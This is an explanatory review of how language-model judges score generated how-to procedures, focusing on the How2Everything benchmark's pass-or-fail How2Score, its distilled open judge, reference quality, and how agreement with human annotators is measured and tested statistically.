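# Language models as judges of generated procedures: agreement with people, reproducibility, and distillation into a small open model

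## Why written procedures are scored by language models

A procedure is an ordered list of steps for reaching a stated goal, such as a recipe or the legal sequence for selling a share in a flat. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, write procedures on request. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that how-to advice makes up about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations, which ranks it fourth among 23 categories of use. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), a project from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Maryland, cites that figure as a reason to measure how good the advice is. The project collects procedures from the web and scores the ones that models write.

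A person can test a recipe by following it, but a researcher who compares a dozen models on thousands of goals cannot carry out every generated procedure. Researchers therefore often have another language model assess the written steps. A language model prompted or trained to assess another model's output is called a judge. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) attribute the popularity of judges to their low cost, scalability and strong alignment with human judgments, but also point to a growing body of work that questions how valid and reliable the verdicts are.

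### Descriptive and executable procedures

Chang and colleagues distinguish descriptive procedures, which represent actions in text, from executable procedures, whose correctness depends on what happens when they are carried out. Computer code is executable, so a tester can run it and compare its output with the correct output. Instructions for replacing a kitchen faucet are descriptive, and testing them would require a faucet, tools and a few hours for every answer.

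Whether a written procedure can be tested by running it depends partly on what checking tools exist. Crochet patterns follow a strict notation, so in *CrochetBench*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a program that compiles a pattern and reports whether it is structurally consistent. They note that validating a recipe, by contrast, requires cooking it. A valid pattern may still produce the wrong object, so for whole patterns that compiled, the researchers also generated an image of the result and compared it with a picture of the real product. *GoViG* (2025) scored generated route directions by the success rate of two navigation programs that followed them.

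Laboratory protocols can include work for both machines and people. In the test set for *LabCompiler* (2026), biologists divided 100 protocols into 643 units of work, marking 376 for machines and 267 for people. Even for the machine units, language models rated, from 0 to 5, whether the generated device instructions performed the correct action.

Most everyday procedures have no tool that can check them. In *StepBench*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention household simulators and formal planning languages as settings where a computer can verify a plan. Neither covers the 6,885 procedures in their benchmark (a standard test set), which come from the instruction site wikiHow.

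### Older measures

The oldest way to score a written procedure is to ask people. In *Goal-Oriented Script Construction* (2021), six annotators, each working in a different language, edited 30 generated procedures apiece, deleting steps that did not belong and moving steps that were out of order. The share of steps they kept measured correctness. In *Take a Break in the Middle* (2023), annotators instead read two procedures for the same goal and chose the one that better achieved it, or answered "Not sure".

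Human rating is expensive to scale. Chang and colleagues paid three annotators $3,600 to label 200 procedures, or $18 per procedure. At that rate, labelling the 7,000 procedures in their full benchmark would cost about $126,000 for each model tested. Scoring all 7,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5 costs around $15.

Word-overlap measures take very little computation. BLEU, which came from machine translation research, counts how many short word sequences in the generated text also occur in a reference text. ROUGE-L, one of a family of measures called ROUGE, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. For how-to writing, the reference is usually the set of steps taken from a source document, called a reference procedure.

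A generated procedure can overlap heavily with the reference text and still fail. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of turning all-purpose flour into cake flour. The reference replaces two tablespoons of the flour with cornstarch and then sifts the mixture. A small model wrote steps that share much of this vocabulary but only measure the flour and sift it repeatedly. Without the cornstarch, the result is still all-purpose flour. Similarly, changing "tighten" to "loosen" reverses an instruction but barely changes its overlap score. A valid procedure can also score poorly because it differs substantially from the reference in wording and detail. For reasons like these, *Learning Complementary Action Modeling from Automotive Maintenance Instructions* (2026) supplements BLEU and ROUGE with human ratings of 100 generated car-repair instructions.

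Overlap can be tested more directly with crochet, because the compiler checks patterns independently. Li and colleagues found that further training on crochet patterns raised models' text scores without improving the share of patterns that executed correctly. They also found that strong models all scored between 0.80 and 0.83 on BERTScore, which compares texts by numerical representations of meaning instead of exact words. The models earned these scores mainly because their output resembled a crochet pattern, and the measure was insensitive to errors in stitch counts.

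Another inexpensive measure is perplexity, which expresses how improbable a model finds a given text. For a reference procedure of N tokens (words or pieces of words), the formula is

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token) ]

where p(token) is the probability that the model gives to each token of the reference, given the goal and the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The calculation does not involve the model's own procedure at all. It measures how well the model predicts one author's wording, and a model that would have described another sound method can come out badly.

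Chang and colleagues compared perplexity with How2Score, the percentage of procedures in which a judge finds no flaw that would defeat the goal. They took nine checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from each of five training runs of the Allen Institute's Olmo models and ranked them by both measures. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.967 for a model with 1 billion parameters but only 0.483 and 0.233 for the two models with 32 billion. These estimates are rough because each uses only nine checkpoints. A low correlation cannot by itself show which measure is wrong, but it does show that perplexity cannot safely replace judging the steps.

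Another approach avoids free-form answers. Rahmani and colleagues shuffled the steps of a procedure and asked models to restore the order, a task that a computer can mark automatically. Across 14 model configurations, accuracy on this task correlated at 0.96 with the validity of the plans that the same models wrote from scratch. The ordering task may therefore be a good, inexpensive indicator of validity, but a language model judged the validity of those plans, so the evidence depends on how reliable that judge is.

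### How judges give verdicts

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main ways to set up a judge. In pairwise judging, the model receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, called single answer grading in the paper, the model receives one answer and scores it, in the simplest case as a pass or a fail.

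Pairwise judging can pick up small differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models. Comparing 20 models on one goal takes 190 pairwise verdicts but only 20 pointwise ones. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two similar answers, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. A more basic limitation for procedures is that the better of two recipes may still be inedible. Pointwise judging addresses whether a given procedure works, though Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changes.

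Either kind of judge can also receive a reference answer. Its value is clearest in a small experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, for 20 judgments in all. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. That number fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when the researchers had it solve the problem separately and then put that solution in the prompt as a reference. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems on its own, but seeing a wrong answer misled it.

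A reference procedure serves a similar purpose for how-to writing. However, a mathematics problem usually has one correct result, while there may be several good ways to glaze nuts, and the source document may contain mistakes. The judge therefore has to use the reference as a guide to what matters but still accept sound alternatives.

### Agreement on preferences

The same 2023 study did much to establish judges as a research tool. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. Excluding the follow-ups, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the voters agreed with one another 81% of the time. The often-repeated finding that a strong judge matches human preferences in over 80% of cases comes from this study.

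Those percentages leave out ties. With ties and order-dependent verdicts included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. The 85% figure is based on 859 of 1,343 votes. Agreement was about 70% when the two models being compared were closely matched and approached 100% when they were very unequal.

Ties remained a problem for a later model. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to judge pairs of responses that users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, had already voted on. GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4.25% of single-turn queries. When both it and the user picked a winner, they agreed about two thirds of the time (2,298 cases against 1,102).

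Even perfect agreement on preferences would not show that a judge can tell whether steps work. People who vote in chatbot comparisons read two answers and pick one without carrying out the instructions. Both the person and the judge could prefer a fluent recipe that fails because it omits the baking time. Chang and colleagues similarly object that preference-style judging can give too much weight to surface qualities such as coherence. Zheng and colleagues found a related weakness when they took 23 answers containing numbered lists and added rephrased copies of the list items. Of the three judges they tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. Judges may show the same weakness when they score procedures, which are also numbered lists.

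Results for a large model also may not hold for a small one. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that the early studies of GPT-4 did not directly establish that smaller models running on a user's own machine judge as reliably.

Researchers now validate judges of procedures with a more suitable test, in which they ask people the same question as the judge, whether a procedure contains a flaw that would prevent the goal. This is a clear improvement, but the human annotators also work from reading, so their labels are informed opinions about what would happen. Chehbouni and colleagues add that agreement with a chosen standard is only one aspect of validity, which should also include the consequences of using the scores.

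### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It should be compared with a baseline, because raters who guess will sometimes agree by chance. Zheng and colleagues put the baseline at 50% for two possible verdicts and 33% for three, which is correct if guesses are spread evenly over the options. In practice, one verdict is often much more common than the other, which raises the baseline.

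Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this by using each rater's own habits:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose that two raters judge 200 procedures and each passes 180 of them:

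| | Rater 2: pass | Rater 2: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: pass | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Rater 1: fail | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They agree on 170 procedures, so A is 85%. By chance, both would pass a procedure with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so C is 82%. Kappa is then 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. It is low because each rater fails 20 procedures but they have only five of those in common, which the 85% does not show. If each rater passed half of the procedures, the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70. Kappa depends on the pass rate, so kappas from data sets with very different pass rates are not directly comparable.

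Krippendorff's alpha, from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D / E

For pass-or-fail labels from two raters, D is the share of items on which the labels differ. E is the share that would differ if one paired labels at random from both raters' pooled labels. In the example, D is 0.15 and E is about 0.18, so alpha is also about 0.17. Alpha has the advantage of working with three or more raters and with missing labels.

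Kappa values are often modest when the categories are open to interpretation. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog commentary on the usage study by Chatterji and colleagues, gives a kappa of 0.46 for people who sorted 149 conversations by topic and 0.13 for ratings of interaction quality.

### Hosted and open judges

Agreement statistics describe a particular judge at a particular time, and it matters who controls that judge. A hosted judge runs on a provider's servers. Users send it requests through an API, an interface between programs, and cannot keep a copy of its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download and store the weights of an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether their judge is proprietary and, if so, whether they offer an open alternative.

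Distillation, one way to produce such an alternative, trains a smaller model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Chang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the teacher for How2Judge, an open judge with 8 billion parameters. Rahmani and colleagues later distilled GPT-5 into another judge of the same size for StepBench.

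## How a generated procedure is turned into a pass or a fail

GPT-5 and How2Judge both apply How2Score, a protocol that gives each generated procedure one of two labels. The judge assigns has_failure if it finds at least one critical failure, a flaw severe enough to prevent someone from achieving the goal or to make the instructions unusable, and no_failure otherwise.

A verdict nominally depends on four inputs: the goal g, a list R of resources such as tools and ingredients, the reference procedure S*, and the generated procedure Ŝ. However, the judge prompt that Chang and colleagues publish includes only the goal and the two procedures. The resource list goes to the model that generates the procedure.

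The judge compares the two lists, explains why each possible problem is or is not serious, and returns a list of critical failures. Each entry has a short description and the numbers of the steps involved, usually one or two, from the reference, the generated procedure or both. An empty list gives no_failure, and anything else gives has_failure. For a set D of test items, the score is the share that pass:

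Score(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ I[J(g, R, S*, Ŝ) = no_failure]

Here J is the label for one item, I[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all items in D. If three procedures have zero, one and four critical failures, the score is one third, or 33.3%. The procedure with four failures counts the same as the procedure with one.

This rule makes long procedures more likely to fail. If every step had an independent 5% chance of containing a critical failure, a procedure with 5 steps would pass 77% of the time and one with 15 steps only 46% of the time. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern across seven models, with each additional required step lowering the odds of passing by about 20% within a topic.

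### What counts as a critical failure

The judge prompt describes eight forms of critical failure and gives examples of most of them. According to the prompt, the list is not exhaustive, and one failure may take several forms at once.

| Form | Meaning | Example from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of the goal | A step conflicts with a condition in the goal | The goal is a lentil dhal made with an oven and a skillet, but the steps use only the stovetop |
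| Contradiction of the reference | A step departs from the reference in a way that prevents the goal | A drying agent goes into the flask before heating instead of at the end |
| Internal inconsistency | Two generated steps conflict | Wood cut into five equal pieces is then arranged from largest to smallest |
| Incoherence | The steps are very hard to read or follow | None |
| Severe vagueness | The steps lack so much essential detail that nobody could use them | A method for analysing an accident begins "Get the basic facts" |
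| Missing critical action | An essential step is absent and nothing implies it | A plan for housebreaking a dog leaves out the praise |
| Bad extra action | An added step is unnecessary, confusing or counterproductive | None |
| Redundant repetition | A step repeats an earlier one, and the reference has no such repetition | A treatment for head lice includes the same shampooing step twice |

The prompt also lists differences the judge should accept. Minor differences in tone, phrasing or level of detail do not count, nor does a change of order that leaves the outcome the same. Extra steps are acceptable if they are neutral or practical, such as storing the leftovers after making a fruit dip. A missing action is also acceptable if another step implies it. For example, a procedure for cleaning car wheels can omit identifying the wheel's finish if it includes a step to follow the manufacturer's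 recommendations for that finish.

Some of the examples fit the definition of a critical failure only loosely. In the dhal example, soaking the lentils for 30 minutes is a critical failure because the reference soaks them for eight hours. Red lentils soften without a long soak, so the dish would probably still turn out. A second shampooing would not obviously ruin a lice treatment either. Both examples train the judge to penalise a departure from the reference that may not prevent the goal. The prompt reinforces this by describing the reference as guaranteed to achieve the goal and asking the judge to rely on outside knowledge as little as possible.

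The rule against vagueness is also difficult to apply consistently. One of the forgiven examples is a simplified procedure for photographing moving subjects, but according to the prompt it would have failed if it had said "appropriate value" instead of "high" or "fast". Chang and colleagues print three models' answers to a harder task, copying a whole ring of DNA with a laboratory method called PCR. The reference gives the temperature and duration of every heating stage. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only that the program should be "optimized" for the purpose, and How2Judge failed it for vagueness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 asked for "appropriate cycling conditions", also without temperatures or times, and passed. The different verdicts are hard to justify. GPT-5 declined to give instructions, which also counts as a critical failure.

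### Selling a share in an apartment

The protocol works as intended in this legal example. The goal is to sell one's share of a jointly owned apartment, following the required procedure for notifying the co-owners, who have the right to buy the share before an outsider does. The table shortens the reference and two of the generated procedures.

| Step | Reference | Gemini 2.5 Pro: has_failure | Claude Opus 4.5: no_failure |
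|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a notice to the co-owners with the conditions of sale | Have a notary draft the notice | Have a notary draft the notice, with price and terms |
| 2 | Have a notary draw up a document with all the conditions | Send the notice and keep the postal receipt | Send the notice to each co-owner by registered mail |
| 3 | Send the document to every co-owner and obtain receipts | Have the notary prepare the sale agreement | Keep the receipt as proof |
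| 4 | Wait 30 days for co-owners to express a wish to buy | Sign the agreement before the notary | Once the waiting period has ended without an acceptance, have the notary prepare the sale document |
| 5 | Sell the share to a third party | Collect the registered document and the final receipt | Sign the document before the notary |

In the Gemini procedure, the seller notifies the co-owners and then signs the sale without giving them time to respond. A measure of fluency or word overlap could easily miss this, because each step is sensible on its own, the procedure reads well, and it includes the same notary, letter and receipt as the reference.

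The order of steps in the Claude procedure differs more from the reference. In the reference, the notary prepares a formal document before the co-owners hear of the sale, but in the Claude procedure this happens after the waiting period. The Claude procedure also mentions a "statutory waiting period" but omits its length of 30 days. The judge accepted both differences, and it also passed a GPT-5 procedure that included the waiting period but not its length.

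The judge listed two critical failures for Gemini: the missing wait, and the transfer of ownership without checking that the wait was over. Both describe the same mistake. A score that counted failures would have penalised it twice, but the pass-or-fail label is the same either way.

The example also depends heavily on its reference. The goal does not name a country, and the rules for selling a share of a home differ between countries. A procedure that is correct under another country's law could fail here because it contradicts the reference.

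### Where the reference procedures come from

Chang and colleagues built their references with How2Mine, a pipeline that extracted and rewrote 351,000 procedures from 980,000 web pages on 14 topics. They concentrated on tutorials and how-to guides because these yielded more usable procedures than blogs, forums and other pages.

A language model first looks for a sequence of at least three concrete actions on each page and writes down the steps and their goal. Simple rules then keep procedures with 5 to 15 steps and discard those that repeat themselves heavily. Next, a language-model filter removes six kinds of material:

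- tasks that revolve around a named person, organisation, website, software product or brand, such as making a pivot table in Microsoft Excel
- purely mathematical calculations, which have a result that a computer can check
- tasks that involve clicking through an interface or typing commands into one
- open-ended creative work, such as writing a poem
- collections of tips that the reader could follow in any order
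- procedures that could not plausibly achieve their goal

When the researchers compared different kinds of page, they extracted a procedure from 87% of 140,000 tutorials. The simple rules cut the share of tutorials remaining to 70%, and the filter cut it to 24%. The full run kept about 36% of its pages, so the percentages from the comparison are only a rough guide to it.

The exclusions make the remaining procedures easier to judge from text alone, because menus change with software updates, for example, and there is no single correct way to write a poem. The exclusions also mean that a How2Score result does not cover some of the procedures people ask chatbots for, such as how to change a phone setting, cancel a subscription or install a program.

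A language model then rewrites the goals and steps that remain. It removes steps for gathering materials, chooses one branch wherever the original offers alternatives, and merges or splits steps so that each contains one main action. It also makes the goal specific enough that the steps are the natural way to reach it. A further prompt extracts the resource list from the rewritten steps, and a last check tests whether the steps are correct, sequential, independent of named entities and well matched to the goal.

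One rewriting rule requires the model to turn any instruction about what to avoid into a positive action or delete it, so a safety warning such as "do not mix this with bleach" can disappear from the reference. Because the judge relies mainly on the reference, it may then pass a generated procedure that lacks that warning.

The benchmark, How2Bench, contains 7,000 of these procedures. The researchers excluded candidates that closely resembled examples in their training data, then drew 500 from each topic. Food and dining therefore has the same weight as religion or industrial work, regardless of how often people ask about each. The overall score is an average over topics, so it does not estimate how often ordinary how-to answers succeed.

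### Whether the references are correct

How2Score can only be as good as its references, because the judge treats them as proven. When Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 assess the references, it accepted 96.6% as valid. This suggests that few are obvious nonsense, but it is weak evidence that they are correct. GPT-4.1 read the steps without carrying them out, so it could miss the same hidden errors as any other reader. The pipeline had already removed procedures that a language model found unreasonable, so a high acceptance rate is unsurprising. The rate also doesn't show how many of the accepted references are wrong, which experts in each field could estimate by checking a random sample.

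The sources vary a good deal in authority. Many of the electronics and hobby procedures come from Instructables, where users post their own projects. The fourth most common source in the religion topic is Spells of Magic, with 117 procedures in the full collection. The printed example for that topic explains how to interpret part of an astrological birth chart. A model can follow the conventions of astrology correctly or incorrectly, but the judge's assurance that the reference achieves its goal does not mean the same thing for astrology as for a car repair.

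The filters also let some unsuitable material through. The printed health example, on preventing leg ulcers, consists of habits such as wearing compression stockings, exercising and applying lotion. Most of these could be done in any order, and the pipeline was supposed to exclude such lists.

If a reference is wrong, a procedure that repeats its mistake may pass, and one that corrects the mistake may fail. These errors affect comparisons between models less than absolute scores, because every model is judged against the same references. They can still bias comparisons against more knowledgeable models, which are more likely to depart from a faulty reference.

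### What the writing model receives

Chang and colleagues give the models under test the goal, the resource list and the exact number of steps in the reference, whereas a user might give only the goal. The prompt contains three worked examples: stopping a door from slamming in 3 steps, building a miniature sand garden in 8, and pairing a digital pen with a tablet in 11. Models trained to follow instructions also receive an explicit request to write each step as one concise sentence with one main action, in the style of the examples.

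These controls make the answers easier to compare. Without them, one model might write four broad steps and another twenty detailed ones, and the researchers had found that more verbose wording alone could raise a score. Asking models to match the examples made their answers much closer in length to the references.

Supplying the list and the number of steps makes the task less realistic, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who wants to cook a Bolivian pork stew does not usually provide a list that includes cumin, cayenne pepper, white corn and bread crumbs, or know that the recipe should have nine steps. The list comes from the reference, so it gives away part of the answer. In the apartment example, the list included a notary, a notarial document, a receipt and a "letter with a list of contents", and all three models used that last, rather unusual phrase.

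The controls can also make the task harder. Gemini used all five of its permitted steps without mentioning the wait, which it might have added as a sixth step if the length had not been fixed. The problem is worse in the PCR task, where the reference puts the entire heating program, with seven temperature settings and a repeated cycle, into a single step. A model that follows the instruction to write one concise sentence may leave out those details and fail for vagueness. There is also no chance for a clarifying question, such as which country the apartment is in, as there would be in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

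### How the score differs from perplexity

How2Score's rank correlation with perplexity ranged from 0.233 to 0.967 across the five Olmo training runs. This suggests that the score does not simply measure how well a model predicts the reference text, even though the judge relies heavily on the reference. The ranks that Chang and colleagues print give slightly lower correlations for two of the runs, 0.917 instead of 0.967 and 0.850 instead of 0.867, but the range remains wide.

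The correlation was lowest in the run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2. Between the last checkpoint of its main training and the end of a further stage called midtraining, How2Score doubled from 17.74 to 35.50, while perplexity on the reference steps worsened slightly, from 6.12 to 6.18. An earlier checkpoint had the best perplexity of the nine but ranked seventh by How2Score.

An experiment on memorisation supports the same conclusion. The researchers continued training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on a mixture that included some source pages up to ten times. Perplexity fell from 10.4 on pages the model had not seen during this stage to 1.4 on pages it had seen ten times, while How2Score for procedures from those pages rose from 14.0 to 16.5. Having almost memorised the source text helped the model only a little in writing steps that passed.

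### Why the judge does not look for the first wrong step

Research on mathematical reasoning often uses a different kind of verdict. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding errors in worked solutions, a model must give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. Steps after the first error are hard to label because they may follow logically from a false premise, so the benchmark requires only the earliest one. In the second phase of data collection for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), human labellers also stopped at the first bad step. They knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, whereas a How2Score judge has a reference procedure but cannot observe the final result.

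Even in mathematics, the location of the first error depends on the labelling rules. The prompt in *Hard2Verify* (2025) counts a step as incorrect if it rests on an earlier error. *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains models to check proofs, marks the first step that lacks a justification, whereas *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. Over three successive checkpoints, a *LeanPRM* model flagged a step earlier than the *ProcessBench* label in 158, then 236, then 379 solutions. The *LeanPRM* researchers suspect that the difference in rules explains most of the model's apparent errors on *ProcessBench*, though they have not tested this directly.

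Everyday procedures make the first error even harder to locate. The Gemini apartment procedure fails because it omits something, so one reader might mark step 3, where the notary starts preparing the sale too early, and another might mark step 4, where the seller signs. If wood is cut into five equal pieces that are later arranged by size, the mistake could be in either the cutting step or the arranging step. Human annotators in the How2Everything project agreed less often on where the first failure was than on whether a procedure had any, so Chang and colleagues chose the pass-or-fail label.

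An early mistake in a procedure does not always make the later steps wrong. *BioPRM* (2026), a system for checking written laboratory protocols, therefore allows several steps to be marked wrong but does not automatically mark those that follow an error. Each wrong step receives one main error type, according to whether the problem lies in the action, the object, a parameter or the state of the materials. A protocol in this data is correct only if every step is correct. How2Score is more lenient because only a critical error fails the procedure. It keeps the step numbers to explain the verdict, but they do not affect the score.

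## How closely the judge matches human annotators

To find out how well language models detect critical failures, Chang and colleagues asked people the same question. They needed several attempts to get human labels consistent enough to serve as a standard.

### The human labels

In early pilots with 300 annotations, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.273. Many annotators were either too strict, flagging every difference from the reference as critical, or too lenient, missing indisputable failures in procedures that read smoothly. Fluent writing can apparently mislead people as well as language models.

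The researchers repeatedly revised the training material and added examples to distinguish harmless variations from critical failures. For instance, a procedure for decorating a terracotta pot as a present may word the message to the recipient differently from the reference, and that is harmless. The final version defines a critical failure, then explains five critical failures and six acceptable variations.

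For the last round, the researchers recruited annotators through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. They gave candidates a short qualification test and chose the three who best understood the task. All three labelled the same 200 procedures. They had to click through every generated step and wait at least 90 seconds before submitting. Anyone who found a failure had to describe it and select the steps involved. Pay averaged $28 an hour. If the full $3,600 went to these 600 annotations, each took about 13 minutes on average.

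Alpha rose to 0.593. The final labels were split almost evenly between passes and failures, so two labels drawn at random would differ about half the time. This alpha therefore means that two annotators disagreed on about 20% of the procedures. The pilot alpha of 0.273 would correspond to about 36% if the pilot labels were also evenly split.

Agreement on the location of the first failure was much lower, with an alpha of 0.307. The comparison with judges uses only the pass-or-fail label, so it does not test a judge's explanations. An annotator might fail the generated recipe for glazed nuts that Chang and colleagues print because it omits the cooking time, and a judge might fail it because it covers the cooled nuts with waxed paper, but the two would still count as agreeing.

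### What the training may have taught

The increase in alpha shows that people can learn to apply the definition fairly consistently. Some of the disagreement in the pilots must have come from unclear instructions or unsuitable annotators, since it did not persist. The researchers changed the training, the examples and the selection of annotators together, so the effect of each change is unknown. The qualification test also favoured people who understood the rule as its designers did, so three equally careful readers who had not passed such a test might agree less.

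Another concern is that training taught annotators the rubric, so that agreement now reflects the rubric more than the quality of the procedures. The judge prompt includes the human annotators' codebook, so an annotator and GPT-5 may reach the same verdict simply because they apply the same instructions in the same way.

The lentil dhal example in the judge prompt shows how this could happen. The recipe fails because of a soaking time that probably makes little difference. An annotator who had learned to treat such departures as critical would fail it, and so would the judge. They would agree, but both could be wrong about whether the recipe works.

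The 200 labels are therefore a good test of whether a model applies How2Score as its designers intended, but a weaker test of whether the procedures work. The annotators still needed some training, because the untrained pilot annotators did not share a standard to compare a judge with. A stronger check would be to carry out a small sample of the recipes and craft projects and compare the results with the labels.

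### Five judges and the human majority

Chang and colleagues gave the same 200 procedures to five language models and compared each model's verdicts with the human majority label. Agreement ranged from 76.5% to 83.0%, with GPT-5 the highest. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 83.7% of the procedures labeled as failing and 82.4% of those labeled as passing.

The researchers publish these percentages without the counts behind them, but simple arithmetic recovers the counts. GPT-5's three percentages fit only two possibilities, in which the majority failed either 92 or 98 of the 200 procedures. The corresponding percentages for How2Judge, which agreed with the same labels 80.5% of the time, fit 98 but not 92. The following table is therefore an inference from rounded figures:

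| | Human majority: fail | Human majority: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: fail | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| GPT-5: pass | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| Total | 98 | 102 | 200 |

GPT-5 agreed with the human annotators on 82 of the 98 procedures they marked as failures and 84 of the 102 they marked as passes, or 83% overall. Because GPT-5 marked exactly half of the procedures as failures, chance agreement is 50%, and Cohen's kappa is (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.66.

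GPT-5's kappa measures its agreement with the annotators' majority vote, while the annotators' alpha of 0.593 measures agreement among individuals. A majority vote is easier to match because it removes some individual slips, so comparing the two figures directly does not show that GPT-5 agrees with people more than they agree with one another.

### Whether the human figure is comparable

Chang and colleagues measured each annotator's agreement with the other two (leave-one-out agreement), which ranged from 84.7% to 88.5%. GPT-5's 83.0% is within a few points of that range, so they suggest that it performs comparably to an individual annotator.

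If one of two annotators passes a procedure and the other fails it, there is no majority label for the third annotator to match. Chang and colleagues do not state how they handled these cases, but their figures suggest that they left them out. For example, 84.7% of 200 procedures is 169.4, which is not a whole number.

The alpha supports the same conclusion. Whenever one annotator disagrees with the other two, two of the three pairs disagree. If an average pair disagreed on about 20% of the procedures, one annotator must have dissented on about 61 of the 200, and all three agreed on the other 139. For a typical annotator, the other two would then agree on about 159 procedures, the 139 unanimous ones plus about 20 on which this annotator dissented. The annotator would match them on 139 of 159, or 87%, which is within the published range. If the researchers had counted ties between the other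 two as disagreements, the figure would have been only 139 of 200, or about 70%.

The two percentages therefore seem to come from different sets of procedures. GPT-5's percentage measures agreement with the majority on all 200, including every procedure that divided the annotators. The human percentage leaves out, for each annotator, about 40 procedures on which the other two disagreed. This probably favors the annotators in the comparison, because procedures that divide people are likely to be harder for a model as well.

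If GPT-5 were scored the same way as the annotators, its score would depend on how many of its 34 disagreements with the majority were on unanimous procedures and how many were on divided ones. The table shows its average agreement with the remaining pair of annotators under four assumptions about that split, using the estimate of 139 unanimous and 61 divided procedures.

| GPT-5's 34 disagreements with the majority | Agreement on the annotators' terms |
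|---|---|
| All on unanimous procedures | 79% |
| Spread evenly over the 200 | 83% |
| 16 on unanimous procedures, 18 on divided ones | 86% |
| All on divided procedures | 93% |

The third assumption is plausible and would place GPT-5 in the middle of the human range. GPT-5 may well perform like an individual annotator, but the published percentages do not establish this. The labels for individual procedures would show whether it does.

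A simpler remedy is to report the judge's agreement with each person separately. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) does this for a benchmark in which models try to work out scientific laws. Kappa between the judge and each of five experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88, from 0.82 to 0.91 and from 0.74 to 0.90 for the study's three kinds of score. Both sets of figures compare two individual raters at a time, so neither set benefits from a majority vote.

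### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

Statisticians would prefer a direct test to comparing percentages by eye. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one that leaves out one human annotator and compares both the judge and that person with the remaining annotators.

For each item, the test calculates what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the omitted annotator, and what share gave the same label as the judge. Whichever has the higher share scores a point, and both score if the shares are equal. If the two remaining annotators disagree, the judge and the omitted annotator each match exactly one of them, so both score and there is no need to discard the item.

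The judge then beats an annotator if its rate of points is significantly higher than the annotator's rate minus an allowance, which is subtracted because human labels cost more. The test repeats this comparison for every annotator and corrects for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, which means two out of three for a panel like the one in How2Everything. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, so 200 procedures with three labels each would be enough. In their experiments, at least one model passed with some form of prompt on nine of ten data sets.

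Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) explain in *AltRA-Test* why a percentage such as 83.0% is hard to interpret without such a test. Individual people also disagree with the majority label, so even a good human annotator would not score 100%. The highest realistic score depends on the task, and researchers usually do not know it.

Their method repeatedly draws a random sample of items that each have several human labels, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and recalculates alpha. By default, the judge passes if disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, grows by no more than 10%. For the How2Everything annotators, whose disagreement is 0.407, alpha could fall from 0.593 to about 0.55. Alpha with the judge's labels included would have to stay above that limit with statistical confidence.

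Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets, and the judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. When they chose the best of five prompting methods for each judge, the number rose to 95, or 47%. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so a model's success on other tasks is weak evidence of whether it can replace people who check how-to instructions. A pass would mean only that the judge preserves what the annotators have in common, which could include a shared mistake.

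### What 200 labels can distinguish

With 200 procedures, GPT-5's score of 83.0% has a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 88%. The interval accounts for random variation in which procedures were sampled, but not for errors in the human labels. The lowest-scoring of the five judges, at 76.5%, has an interval of about 70% to 82%, which overlaps with GPT-5's.

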